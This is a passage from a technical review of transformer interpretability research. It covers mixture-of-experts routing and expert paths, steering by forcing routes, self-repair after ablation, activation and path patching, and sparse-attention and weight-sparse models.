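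The blind part has no influence on the router's current choice, yet a probe can predict that choice from it two times in three, because the blind and visible parts come from the same token in the same context. Suppose the visible part indicates that a word names an animal, and the blind part indicates that the word is "dog". A probe can learn that "dog" goes with the expert for animals. Replacing the blind part would make the probe predict the wrong expert, but it wouldn't change the router's choice.

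A direction that is blind relative to one router can still affect routing in the next layer, because that layer's router has different rows. In the example with tokens A and B, the next router could have the rows (0, 1) and (0, −1). After expert 1 writes, token A is at (2, 2) and token B is still at (2, −3), so the next router sends A to its first expert and B to its second. The second coordinate, which the first router could not measure, completely determines this choice.

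Ye and colleagues interpret the probe results as a hand-off, in which experts transform content into the control signal for the next layer. But in the example, token A would be at (2, 1) without the expert's write and would still go to the first expert, because the stream keeps whatever no module has cancelled. The probes cannot show how much of the next router's input an expert has just prepared and how much was already there. *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this question more directly by dividing a routing decision into contributions from earlier components. The additive stream makes this division possible, as it does in direct logit attribution.

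The comparison between the two parts is also uneven. The visible part has at most 128 dimensions and the blind part has well over a thousand, so a probe on the blind part has far more inputs to predict from. Ye and colleagues say that the visible part holds "almost no information" about the next layer's choice, but an accuracy of 35% is much better than the 1–3% expected from guessing evenly among 32 to 128 experts.

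Labzin and colleagues found further evidence of continuity. In four MoE models, they fitted a linear map from each layer's visible coordinates, corrected for the average row, to those of the next layer. These maps accounted for 49–79% of the variance. A single map for all layers accounted for only 3–22%, but this rose to 39–71% after they rotated each layer's coordinates into a common system. Part of the layer-to-layer rotation that Ye and colleagues describe in the control signal therefore follows a regular pattern that a change of coordinates reveals.

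Labzin and colleagues also tried subspaces of the same size that captured the most variation in the whole stream. These were easier to predict from one layer to the next, but they identified only 41–80% of the chosen experts, compared with about 99% or more for the router's own subspace. The router's subspace therefore does capture what matters for the current choice of experts, even if that part of the stream lasts longer than the probes suggested.

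An alternative is to give routers a separate place to store information. Javat and Kazakov (2026), in *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, added a vector of 128 numbers that only the routers read. When they removed its contribution to the routing scores, the chosen pair of experts changed in 88% of decisions in one family of small models and 70% in another. Their routers still read the ordinary stream too, so the vector gives a traceable history for only part of each decision.

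### From experts to paths

Ye and colleagues conclude that the natural unit of interpretation is an expert path, the sequence of experts that process a token across layers. They recorded the top-scoring expert in each of layers 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b for about 10 million English, Chinese and Spanish tokens, and grouped the tokens that had identical sequences of nine experts. One group contained words for exhibitions in English and Chinese. Another contained "cholesterol", "sugar", the Spanish word for fat and the Chinese term for blood lipids.

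The same token can also take different paths. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the researchers traced 500 colons in three roles: before a type in Python code, before a list in prose, and between hours and minutes. The three roles produced visibly different bundles of paths. But the surrounding text also differed, since one set came from programs and another from schedules and server logs, so the paths may reflect the kind of text as much as the colon's function. Wang and colleagues saw a similar effect with the word "apple". At the first layer, it went to much the same experts in everyday text and in code, but the experts differed more and more in later layers.

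Paths unsurprisingly have narrower meanings than experts. With 32 experts in each of nine layers, there are about 35 trillion possible paths for 10 million tokens. Tokens that share a path must be similar enough to be routed to the same expert at all nine layers, rather than at just one. Almost any sufficiently fine division of the stream would produce coherent groups, as the control experiment by Ye and colleagues confirms. They clustered tokens separately by the visible part, the blind part and the whole stream vector, and kept groups that stayed together from layer 8 to layer 16. In all three cases, at least 95% of the groups they sampled were interpretable.

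Ten tokens from a group based on the blind part included only 1.1 distinct tokens on average, so the group was usually one word repeated. The average was 1.4 for groups based on the whole stream vector and 4.3 for groups based on the visible part. These averages are better evidence than the examples of paths, because they show that routers in the middle layers respond to something more abstract than the particular word. Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) support this in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, where they used parallel texts in several languages and found that routing depended on the language in early and late layers but was much more alike across languages in the middle.

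The abstraction is limited, because a token's full expert path still carries information about its surface form. Ye and colleagues report that language, token identity and position lie mainly in the blind part. Yet *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* describes a small network that recovered the exact token 63% of the time from the experts chosen for it in all 24 layers of gpt-oss-20b. A larger network that used the choices for 32 tokens in a row recovered 91%. The findings are compatible, because the early and late layers reveal more about the token than the middle layers do, and small amounts of information from many layers add up.

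The grouping also leaves out much of the computation, because it uses only the top-scoring expert and gpt-oss-20b runs four per token. Ye and colleagues describe thousands of coherent groups but don't report what share of tokens belong to one. Two tokens can also be routed to the same expert and receive different writes, as in the example of tokens A and B.

### Forcing tokens onto a path

A token's path could be a good indicator of its meaning without having much effect on the output. Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) tested this effect in *What MoE Routing Controls* by sending tokens along paths they would not normally take. For a concept such as religion, they ran a few typical words through Qwen3-30B-A3B and noted which expert most often scored highest at each layer. They then added 8 to the scores of those experts while the model generated text, usually in layers 16 to 31. The router filled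 the remaining seven places at each layer as usual. For comparison, they gave the same boost to randomly chosen experts.

A path built in this way is a composite. At a typical layer, 47% of the religious tokens shared one expert, compared with 19% of ordinary tokens. If routing at each layer were independent, only about six religious tokens in a million would follow the whole 16-layer path. Routing choices are correlated across layers, so the true share is probably higher, but a composite path is still different from the identical paths that Ye and colleagues grouped.

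In the first experiment, which concerned format, the researchers pushed colons that precede a type in Python code onto the path of colons in clock times, this time in layers 8 to 39. Digits made up 8.7% of the characters the model wrote next without the change, 79.2% with it, and 1.8% with a random path. However, the output was rarely a sensible time; one continuation was "188108824081".

Concepts had a weaker effect on the text. Athmaram and colleagues built a religion path from Chinese words and used it on 60 neutral English prompts, such as "Let me tell you about". The probability of English religious words rose from about 0.12% with a random path to 0.83% with the religion path, a 7.1-fold increase. Chinese and English words share no tokens, so the path did more than repeat the words used to build it. But the generated text changed little. A money path made money words 3.6 times as probable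 as a random path did, but they stayed at about 1% of the text.

The researchers suggest that digits reinforce themselves, because a number already in the text makes more digits likely. To test this, they changed the route for only the first few tokens. Changing it for the first token raised the share of digits from 0.085 to 0.21, and changing it for the first four raised the share to 0.60. A religious word would have to appear before it could make more religious words likely, and with a probability below 1% it seldom does. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments tested only the part about digits.

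Much of the effect depends on how strongly the intervention favours one expert. Adding 8 to an expert's score multiplies the score's exponential by about 3,000 and raises the expert's weight to around 0.96, compared with 0.42 for a typical top-scoring expert, so the other seven contribute almost nothing. The religion experts still raised the probability of religious words to 3.45 times its normal level at a nominal weight of 0.42, but the effect disappeared at an equal share of one eighth. Random experts did not raise the probability at any weight tested. Which expert runs therefore matters, but the headline figures come from a state the model would rarely enter without the intervention.

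Athmaram and colleagues say that their method leaves each expert's input unchanged, so any change in the output comes from the choice of experts. This is strictly true only at the first layer they alter. Later layers read a stream that already contains different writes, so their other routers can choose different experts.

The results also varied by concept. Of the nine concepts, religion and money responded strongly, law responded weakly, and the other six did not respond reliably. The path for nature raised the probability of religious words and lowered that of words about nature. Neither the rarity nor the distinctiveness of a concept's words explained the differences.

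Results for the religion path also varied widely across four models:

| Model | Experts run per token | Concepts with their own path, out of six | Probability of religious words, relative to a random path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 6 | 7.1 |
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 6 | 1.3 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 4 of 60 | 3 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 of 64 | 5 | 0.2 |

Athmaram and colleagues report no effect on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, where the religion path did worse than a random one. They suggest that steering works better when concepts have distinct paths, but their own figures give this little support, because Qwen1.5-MoE had the fewest distinct paths and the second-largest effect. Models also weight their experts differently, which complicates the comparison. OLMoE does not rescale the chosen experts' weights to sum to one, so the same boost more than doubled their total. In the format experiment,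 the boost had no effect on OLMoE until the researchers restored the normal total. The share of digits then rose from 0.04 to 0.28.

Steering is easier in a model designed for it. In Ternovtsii and Bilak's model, which has single-neuron experts, a shift towards one expert raised the total probability of words about time from 0.17 to 0.49. The models are not directly comparable, because words about time are much more common than religious words, but the absolute change is far larger than any that Athmaram and colleagues obtained for a concept.

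These interventions show what a path can do when someone imposes it, but not whether the model relies on it in ordinary use. Athmaram and colleagues made a first attempt to test this by removing one expert that the model had chosen itself on prompts about religion. This lowered the probability of religious words by 0.26 percentage points more than removing a comparable expert did, with a confidence interval from a fall of 0.62 to a rise of 0.04. Ordinary models tolerate the loss of single experts well, so this null result is little evidence of whether they rely on whole paths, which nobody has yet removed in this way.

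### Whether the studies measure the same thing

These findings seem to contradict Herbst and colleagues, whose labels for single experts mostly scored above 0.8. To compare the two approaches, Lasy and colleagues wrote descriptions from 45 features per expert and from examples in which each feature was present but the router chose other experts. A language model then used the descriptions to judge whether an expert had run on marked tokens in new passages. These descriptions scored 0.60 on OLMoE and 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b. Descriptions written with Herbst and colleagues' method scored 0.31 and 0.38 on the same test.

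Part of the gap between 0.8 and 0.31 comes from the different mix of examples in the two tests. Herbst and colleagues used 10 positive and 10 negative examples per expert, while Lasy and colleagues used 15 and 85. A label that leads a judge to accept 80% of the positives and 20% of the negatives would score 0.80 in the first test. In the second, the same label would yield 12 correct acceptances and 17 false ones, and would score only 0.55. A score of 0.60 on the harder test is therefore respectable, and the mix of examples is enough to explain a drop from 0.8 to about 0.55.

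The rest of the drop does. Herbst and colleagues tested only an expert's largest writes, whereas Lasy and colleagues drew positive examples from every passage in which the expert ran and told the judge to apply stricter standards. On OLMoE, 19% of the descriptions written by the older method were so narrow that they scored zero. For example, if an expert runs for both preprocessor directives and spices, but its largest writes all occur in code, the label "preprocessor directives" would do very well on the first test and fail on every passage about cooking in the second.

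Both descriptions can be correct for the same expert, since one covers its largest writes and the other covers when it runs. The second is still an incomplete account of when the expert runs. On gpt-oss-20b, one version of the method by Lasy and colleagues had a precision of 0.47, so the expert had not run in more than half of the passages the judge accepted.

Studies of paths describe the tokens that take each path, but they don't directly show what any expert on it adds to the stream. Wang and colleagues likewise measured which experts ran, without examining what those experts wrote to the stream. None of this refutes the findings that many experts contain clean neurons and that some have a consistent effect on particular words. An expert that closes LaTeX formulas can do so reliably even if the router also sends it many other kinds of token.

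The evidence favours longer descriptions over single labels, and paths over experts for sorting tokens by meaning. In one experiment by Athmaram and colleagues, steering the full middle band of layers raised the probability of a concept's words by a factor of 17 to 28, while steering only the few experts shared by its Chinese and English words raised it by a factor of 2 to 4. But a path is a poor substitute for a module when the aim is to inspect parts of a model separately, because finding even one token's path requires running every layer up to the path's end.

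## How changing one module changes the others

Changing one module of a transformer before training leads the other modules to learn different weights. Changing it after training leaves the other weights the same, but later modules read a different residual stream and so write different vectors to it. Researchers who remove parts of a trained model therefore have to account for changes in what later modules write. Designers who rebuild a part to make it easier to inspect also have to consider how the change will affect what the other modules learn.

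### What attention learns beside different feed-forward parts

In *Sparsity Moves Computation*, Smithline and Mascioli (2026) trained one-layer transformers that differed only in their feed-forward part. The main task was to add 7 to a three-digit number and write the answer one digit at a time, starting with the ones digit. For 593, the answer is 600, so the model has to carry a 1 twice.

The experiment compared four designs. The first was an ordinary dense block with 256 neurons. The second was a gated linear unit (GLU), which takes two linear readings of the stream, applies a nonlinear function to one and multiplies the results. The third was a mixture of experts (MoE) that split the dense block into four experts of 64 neurons and ran one per token. The fourth was an MoE with GLUs as its experts. All four had nearly the same number of parameters, but each token in the MoE designs could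 use only about a quarter of them.

Every design learned the task almost perfectly. Smithline and Mascioli then set the feed-forward output to zero and counted how many digits the model still got right. The table gives the results, including those for three control models, with standard deviations over five training runs where available.

| Feed-forward part | Neurons available to each token | Accuracy once it is gone |
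|---|---|---|
| Dense | 256 | 11.9% ± 3.6 |
| GLU | 170 | 9.7% ± 2.4 |
| MoE | 64 | 44.3% ± 12.5 |
| MoE with GLU experts | 42 | 41.7% ± 2.8 |
| Control: narrow dense block | 64 | 23.7% ± 5.3 |
| Control: MoE with a random router | 64 | 49.1% ± 9.5 |
| Control: MoE running two experts | 128 | 18.7% |

With only attention left, the MoE model got nearly four times as many digits right as the dense model. Removing only attention left the MoE model with lower accuracy, 16.8% compared with 32.3% for the dense model. Consistent with these results, direct logit attribution on the intact models showed that attention supplied about 60% of the correct digit's logit in the MoE model and about 40% in the dense one.

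The attention heads also differed between the two models, although the attention design was identical. For the tens and hundreds digits, the strongest head supplied 29% of attention's contribution in the dense model and 63% in the MoE model. A description of the heads in one model would probably be wrong for the other.

When the researchers froze attention at its random starting weights and trained everything else, the MoE model still reached 100% accuracy, so the experts were large enough to learn the additions. The model also reached 100% when they froze the feed-forward part instead, so attention can learn the additions too. The feed-forward design influences how much of the task each part learns during training.

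### What the controls isolate

An MoE layer uses fewer neurons per token than a dense block. It also applies different neurons to different tokens, and its router learns which experts each token goes to.

The narrow dense block differs from the dense model's block only in its number of neurons. It has 64, like a single expert, and every token uses all of them. Narrowing the block raised the model's accuracy without its feed-forward part from 11.9% to 23.7%, about a third of the gap between the dense and MoE models.

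Smithline and Mascioli tested a random router, which restored the division of tokens among experts. They froze it at its starting weights so that it could not adapt its choices to the task. Accuracy was 49.1%, about the same as with a learned router. They conclude that dividing tokens among experts accounts for the rest of the gap, whether or not the router learns to specialise the experts.

Running two experts per token lowered accuracy to 18.7%, close to the dense model's. This confirms that the shift depends on tight routing. But the control both doubles the available neurons and makes the division among experts less strict, so it doesn't show which change matters more.

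A further test suggests that the effects of the two causes do not simply add together. The researchers widened each GLU expert to 170 neurons, as many as the single GLU has. Accuracy fell from 41.7% to 18.3%, compared with 9.7% for the single GLU. At equal width, dividing the tokens among experts added about 9 points, far less than the 21-point difference between the narrow block and the MoE model.

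Five runs are also too few to tell how much learned routing matters. Given the spread between runs, the difference between learned and random routing has a standard error of about 7 points, so learning could plausibly add or subtract 10 points. The 32-point gap between the dense and MoE models is much less likely to be due to chance.

The learned routers sometimes produced experts that are easy to label. In one run with GLU experts, a single expert received 88% of the tokens that required adding 7. Across the five runs, removing the expert that handled most of these tokens lowered accuracy on them by 38 points, but lowered accuracy on tokens that required carrying a 1 by only 6 points. A label such as "adds seven" would be reasonable for such an expert, but it would leave out that attention had also learned to do part of the addition.

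### A shift that ablation misses

In the counting task, the model reads a list of ten tokens and reports how often each one occurs. Without the feed-forward part, the dense model scored 11.5% and the MoE model 12.0%, so attention seems to contribute about equally in both.

A different measurement contradicts this. Smithline and Mascioli trained a linear probe to read the count from the stream immediately after attention wrote to it. The probe was right 75.5% of the time in the dense model and 90.3% in the MoE model. Compared with a probe on the starting vectors, attention raised accuracy by 57 percentage points in the dense model and 72 in the MoE model.

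Attention therefore does more of the counting in the MoE model, but the model still needs the feed-forward part to turn the result into an answer. Ablation measures whether the model still works after a module is removed, so a module can be indispensable even when another has taken over much of its work.

The third task was to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Without the feed-forward part, the MoE model scored 7.5% and the dense model 1.3%, while guessing would give 0.9%. Attention can't replace much of the feed-forward part here, because the task needs nonlinear functions that attention does not supply. The comparison between the models is uneven, since two of the five dense models never learned the task.

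This task showed another effect of the feed-forward design. Networks often solve the task with neurons whose activity rises and falls periodically as the answer increases. On average, a single frequency accounted for 34% of a neuron's variation in the dense model, 48% in the MoE model and only 17% in the GLU model. But along the main direction of variation across the GLU's neurons, a single frequency accounted for 49%, about the same as in the MoE model. The GLU had learned a similar periodic structure but spread it over many neurons, so someone inspecting them one at a time would miss most of it.

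These models have one layer and a stream of 64 or 128 dimensions. Those in the main experiments also lack normalisation, and the differences between designs shrank when the researchers added it. Smithline and Mascioli do not claim that the figures apply to large language models. A deep model has many more modules that could take over work, so the shift there could be smaller, larger or harder to locate.

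### Why additive writes do not have additive effects

After training, the weights are fixed, but the outputs of later modules still depend on those of earlier ones. John Hewitt's note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* shows why the additive form of the stream does not prevent this. Let uⱼ be the function module j applies to the stream, and let xⱼ be the stream after module j adds its output.

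Now add a vector v to the stream after module q, and mark the changed values with a prime. The next module reads x_q + v instead of x_q, so it writes u(x_q + v). The module after that reads a stream containing both v and this changed write. Continuing to any later module ℓ gives

x′_ℓ = x_ℓ + v + Σⱼ [uⱼ(x′ⱼ₋₁) − uⱼ(xⱼ₋₁)], with j running from q + 1 to ℓ.

Each bracket is a later module's reaction, as in the earlier two-module example, but now each reaction also depends on those before it. Doubling v need not double the whole change, because feed-forward blocks, attention and normalisation are all nonlinear.

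For example, two writes to the neuron described earlier, which computes ReLU(u + v − 1), can have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. The neuron adds 1 if two modules each write 1 to it, but nothing if only one does.

Hewitt concedes that the stream is a linear function of the writes, but only in a trivial sense. In a network without a residual stream, the current state is also a linear function of the layers' outputs, with a weight of 1 on the last layer's output and 0 on all earlier ones. Hewitt accepts that researchers can often steer a model by adding a vector to its stream, but treats this as an experimental finding that the architecture does not guarantee.

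### Layers that undo part of the previous write

In many models, a layer tends to oppose what the layer before it wrote. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the directions of layers' writes on about 100,000 tokens, counting each layer's attention and feed-forward block together. In five of seven model families, the writes of neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Layers further apart mostly wrote in unrelated or similar directions. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the pattern.

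The researchers tested whether the later layer was reacting to the earlier one by rescaling the earlier layer's write before the later layer read it. The opposition varied almost linearly with the size of the write, strengthening when the write was doubled and weakening when it was shrunk. In the early layers, when the write was removed entirely, the next layer often wrote in the missing direction instead.

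The later layer opposes the earlier layer's writes only along some directions. Patrawala and colleagues approximated the later layer by a linear function around its actual input and examined the directions that the earlier layer used most. Along many of them, a write of 1 made the later layer write about −1, which cancels it. Along others, the later layer added roughly 0.5 in the same direction.

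They suggest that one layer writes features for several interpretations and the next removes those that do not fit the context. For the token "202" in "1,808,202", a layer might write features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove the wrong ones. They did not test this explanation, and they leave open whether MoE models behave the same way. But the measurements show that a list of the features one layer writes can include some that last for only one layer. The measurements also come from undisturbed runs, so this dependence is not a side effect of ablation.

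### Self-repair

When later modules compensate for the loss of an earlier one, researchers call this self-repair. They first noticed it in 2022 in GPT-2 Small, where removing the heads that normally copy a name made backup heads more active. One suspected cause was dropout, a training method that switches off parts of a network at random. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues showed that dropout isn't necessary for self-repair, because they found the effect in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without it. They named the effect after the Hydra, the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

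Rushing and Nanda measure self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the removed module's direct effect. Suppose module A has a direct effect of 2 logits, and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.5. Self-repair is then −0.5 − (−2) = 1.5 logits.

At least two mechanisms could produce these numbers. Module B might be a counterweight that writes −1.5 while A is present and nothing after A is removed, or a backup that writes nothing while A is present and 1.5 after A is removed. The table shows how the logit changes in each case.

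| Experiment | B is a counterweight | B is a backup |
|---|---|---|
| Remove A | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Remove A, but hold B's write at its original value | −2 | −2 |
| Remove B | +1.5 | 0 |
| Remove A and B | −0.5 | −2 |

Removing A alone doesn't distinguish these cases, and neither does holding B fixed. Removing B alone reveals the counterweight, but a backup then looks exactly like a module that does nothing. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove more generally in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a dormant backup and an irrelevant module can have the same activations, gradients and effect when removed, so no score computed from these measurements can distinguish them.

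Gong and colleagues removed the three mover heads from the GPT-2 Small circuit for choosing between two names. The correct name's lead over the other name fell from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers also held the backup heads at their original outputs, the lead fell by a further 0.57. That is only about half of the 1.11-logit rise in the backup heads' direct contribution, so other modules may have compensated in turn.

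Ahmad and colleagues examined the same circuit and reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. Of the ten heads their intervention could reach, seven responded linearly, and all seven met their definition of a counterweight. That definition requires only that a head's contribution rises as the signal falls, so a counterweight can still help the correct answer in the intact model. For example, a group of heads that contributes 1.68 − 1.11s, where s is the strength of the mover heads' signal, would contribute 0.57 normally (s = 1) and 1.68 with the signal gone. Gong and colleagues also found that the backups' response grew as more of the mover heads were removed, which is consistent with a steady slope but could also come from heads that switch on at different thresholds.

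Normalisation can also offset part of the loss from removing a head. If the head contributes 0.5 to a final logit of 15, removing it should leave 14.5. But if normalisation scales up what remains by just 2%, the logit is 14.79, which recovers more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda saw this effect even for heads in the last layer, which have no later modules to respond. However, normalisation explains little of the backup behaviour in GPT-2 Small. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation factors fixed, the backup heads kept about 80% of the growth in their importance.

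### Self-repair and redundancy among experts

The figures for GPT-2 Small come from a model without experts. The closest evidence on MoE models comes from Engmann and colleagues, who found that OLMoE tolerates the loss of most active experts in early and middle layers but not in the last. Self-repair would produce this pattern, because no later layer can compensate for the last one. But early experts also write much smaller vectors, and experts in the same layer may duplicate one another, either of which could also explain the pattern. To separate these explanations, one could remove the same expert twice, once letting later layers respond and once holding their outputs fixed. Engmann and colleagues ran only the first version.

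They also tested whether simpler statistics could replace ablation. At 200 token positions per test, they ranked the active experts by how often they run, the size of their activations, how much those activations vary, or their average routing weight, then compared the effects of removing the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked experts. None of the four statistics reliably predicted which removal would do more damage at any tested layer of three MoE models. The samples were too small to rule out weak relationships, but the statistics are a poor substitute for ablation.

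Averages can hide an ablation's large effects at some positions. When Engmann and colleagues removed seven of the eight active experts from OLMoE's last layer, the median rise in loss was below 0.02 nats, but the rise was at least 2.6 nats at the worst-affected 5% of positions.

### What removing one module can establish

If removing a module damages the output, the model depended on what that module wrote to the residual stream for that input, relative to whatever replaced it. The size of the damage is the module's total effect, which matters to someone who plans to delete the module. If the damage is small, the experiment alone can't show whether the module is unimportant or the rest of the model compensated for its removal.

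The effect of an ablation also depends on what replaces the module's output. Common replacements are zero, the module's average output, and its output on another prompt. Ahmad and colleagues place all of these on one scale, where +1 is the original value, −1 is the value from a matched statement with the opposite verdict, and 0 is halfway between and carries no information about the verdict. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false counterpart. Setting the activation to 4 removes the signal. Setting it to 0 gives a score of −4 for the true statement, far past the −1 of a full reversal. For the false statement it gives +4, which strengthens the signal that the ablation was meant to remove.

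Rushing and Nanda nevertheless defend ablation for finding circuits. A circuit only has to include the important modules, and a few modules usually matter far more than the rest, so they will often still rank highest despite partial repair. This is a good argument when repair is partial and similar for all modules. But Rushing and Nanda also found that the amount of repair varied greatly from token to token, and that removing a head sometimes improved the prediction.

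### Joint ablation and patching

Removing modules together recovers part of what single ablations miss. Suppose A has a direct effect a, B originally contributes b, and B offsets r when A disappears. If nothing after B reacts, removing A loses a − r, removing B loses b, and removing both loses a + b. The joint loss exceeds the sum of the separate losses by

(a + b) − (a − r) − b = r.

This gives 1.5 for both the counterweight and the backup in the table. In GPT-2 Small, Gong and colleagues found that removing the mover heads and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

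Choosing which modules to remove together is difficult. OLMoE's 1,024 experts form about 524,000 pairs and 178 million groups of three. Gong and colleagues avoid testing every combination by starting from a known set of modules. They measure how much the output changes when they remove each remaining module, first with the known set in place and then without it. A module whose effect is larger without the set is likely a backup for it. On GPT-2 Small, ranking heads by this increase placed a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The figure fell to 40% when they started from other groups of three heads whose removal did similar damage, so the method identifies backups for the particular heads removed.

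The score was less informative in twelve further tests on four kinds of mechanism. Its rank correlation with directly measured repair averaged only 0.12, although it was positive in eleven of the tests. The method also needs a suitable starting set, which in GPT-2 Small came from earlier work on the whole circuit.

Researchers can also replace a module's output with its output on a different prompt, a method called activation patching. This keeps the replacement closer to values the model normally produces, but it does not isolate the module. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the measured effect also includes interactions with other modules. In the same GPT-2 circuit, modules whose importance depends on the state of others seemed either to have no effect or to be more important than they were.

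Path patching, which Rushing and Nanda recommend, changes a write only for chosen readers. In the example with A and B, hiding A's write from the output while B still reads it lowers the logit by 2. Hiding it only from B raises the logit by 1.5. These effects add up to the total change of −0.5, so B accounts for the difference between the total change and the direct effect of −2.

If modules run in sequence and each can read all earlier writes, every module added after A doubles the number of paths from A's write to the output. Ten such modules give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths. The separate effects of these paths may not add up to the total effect, because a nonlinear module can combine what arrives by several paths. Researchers therefore have to choose a few paths to test, and their choice depends on what they already know about the modules along them.

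## Sparse attention and sparse weights

Researchers would have far fewer paths to check if most of the connections between modules did not exist. Several groups have trained transformers with fewer connections for this reason, some by restricting which tokens exchange information and others by restricting which stream coordinates a unit can use.

### What each kind of sparsity removes

At position i, an attention head adds the vector

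Σⱼ αᵢⱼ W R xⱼ

to the stream. Here xⱼ is the stream vector at position j, αᵢⱼ is the head's attention weight from i to j, and R and W are the matrices with which it reads and writes. Sparse attention makes most of the weights αᵢⱼ zero. Expert routing does the same to the weights gᵢ that multiply the experts' outputs. In both cases R and W stay full, so any head or expert that acts can still use every coordinate. Sparse weights put the zeros in R and W themselves.

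| Kind of sparsity | What is mostly zero | What it limits | Coordinates an active unit can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | Attention weights between positions | Which positions a head reads | All |
| Expert routing | Experts' weights on a given token | Which parameters run | All |
| Sparse activations | Neurons' activations on a given token | Which neurons write | All |
| Sparse weights | Entries of the read and write matrices | Which coordinates a unit reads or writes | A few |

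A model can become much more readable without any change to the shared residual stream. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories and let only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer activate on any token. A language model described what activates each of 100 neurons, then used the descriptions to classify new examples. It was right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons from a dense model with the same loss. But each active neuron still writes to all 256 dimensions of the stream, where any later neuron can read its output.

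With sparse weights, most virtual weights are exactly zero. The virtual weight r·w is a sum over the coordinates that both the reader and the writer use. If each uses 4 of 2,048 coordinates, chosen at random, more than 99% of reader-writer pairs have none in common. The post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* says the method's main advantage is that connections are guaranteed to be sparse and to include no interference weights. This guarantee holds if each coordinate carries one feature, but if the model has more features than coordinates, some features must still overlap.

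Sparse weights also give the axes of the stream a meaning. The rotations that make an ordinary transformer's axes arbitrary would usually make a sparse matrix dense. For example, a neuron that reads only the first of two coordinates has r = (1, 0). After a 45-degree rotation, it has r = (0.71, 0.71) and reads both. A limit on nonzero weights therefore rules out most rotations, so it is reasonable to ask what a single coordinate, such as 985, represents.

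### Sparse attention with dense reads and writes

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, fine-tuned two existing models to use as few attention connections as possible. In each head, every pair of positions has a gate that opens with probability σ(qᵢ·kⱼ). The vectors qᵢ and kⱼ are the query and key with which the head compares the two positions, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. If the gate is closed, the head brings over nothing from position j. The fine-tuning minimised the expected number of open gates,

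Σᵢⱼ σ(qᵢ·kⱼ), summed over all layers, subject to loss ≤ τ.

The researchers set the limit τ slightly above the original loss, at 3.50 nats instead of 3.48 for GPT-2 and 2.29 instead of 2.25 for OLMo-7B. Both models ended within 0.01 nats of the limit, with only 0.22% of connections open in GPT-2 and 0.44% in OLMo-7B. They trained GPT-2 on 64-token texts, so this leaves no more than about nine open connections per head in a whole text. In most positions, a typical head therefore adds nothing that depends on the text, which makes its activation condition much narrower.

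To measure the size of a circuit, they ranked the heads by importance and counted how many top-ranked heads it took to account for 90% of a model's preference for the right answer. For a prompt in which GPT-2 had to copy a letter from an earlier sequence, the sparse version needed 9 heads and the original needed 61. Across all the tasks and both models, the sparse circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections between positions.

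Connections drop partly because the sparse GPT-2 has about 450 times fewer of them in total. The drop in heads is better evidence of simpler circuits, since the training objective did not include the number of heads.

The surviving heads still read and write dense vectors. The gates turn connections between positions on or off, but they leave the query, key and value matrices dense. An open gate in GPT-2 lets a head read all 768 coordinates at one position and write to all 768 at another.

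In one example, the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is" leads to the answer "small". Five heads carried 80% of the influence from "large" to "small" in the sparse model, compared with more than forty in the original. Draye and colleagues traced these heads' keys to features for both "opposite" and "large", and their queries to features at the last token. The sparse pattern shows which tokens each head attends to, but explaining why still requires knowing what earlier modules wrote to the residual stream.

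### Training with one weight in a thousand

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, restricted the weights instead. They trained transformers on Python code. Most of their experiments used eight layers and a stream of 2,048 coordinates, which they call channels. After every training step, they kept the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with full matrices and reduced the share of entries they kept over the first half of training. A weight set to zero can become nonzero again, because the optimiser still computes updates for it.

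In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so a neuron that could read 2,048 channels reads only a few. By this standard, an ordinary mixture-of-experts model is dense, since nearly all of its weights are nonzero even though it uses few of them on each token.

These models deliberately keep one dense part, a table that links the latest token directly to the output scores, so that the sparse weights do not have to memorise which tokens commonly follow which. A reader can look up any entry in this table, and the entries do not depend on each other, whereas the weight from "IN" to "utions" in the one-layer transformer came from 256 shared dimensions.

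Gao and colleagues' method keeps only the largest quarter of the values that a layer reads from the residual stream or writes to it. This does not make the stream sparse, because writes from many layers accumulate and a channel rarely holds exactly zero. But the stream's activations became sparser as the weights did, as measured by kurtosis, which is high when a few large values stand out among many small ones.

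### Finding the circuit for a task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two next tokens. For each task, they pruned the model to the smallest set of nodes that could still do the task. A node is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or one channel of the residual stream at the point where a layer reads or writes it. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The pruning algorithm learns which nodes to delete and freezes each deleted node at its average value over ordinary training text. The target loss is 0.15 nats, or a typical probability of 86% for the correct token.

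The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar loss on ordinary text. Deleting only a circuit severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

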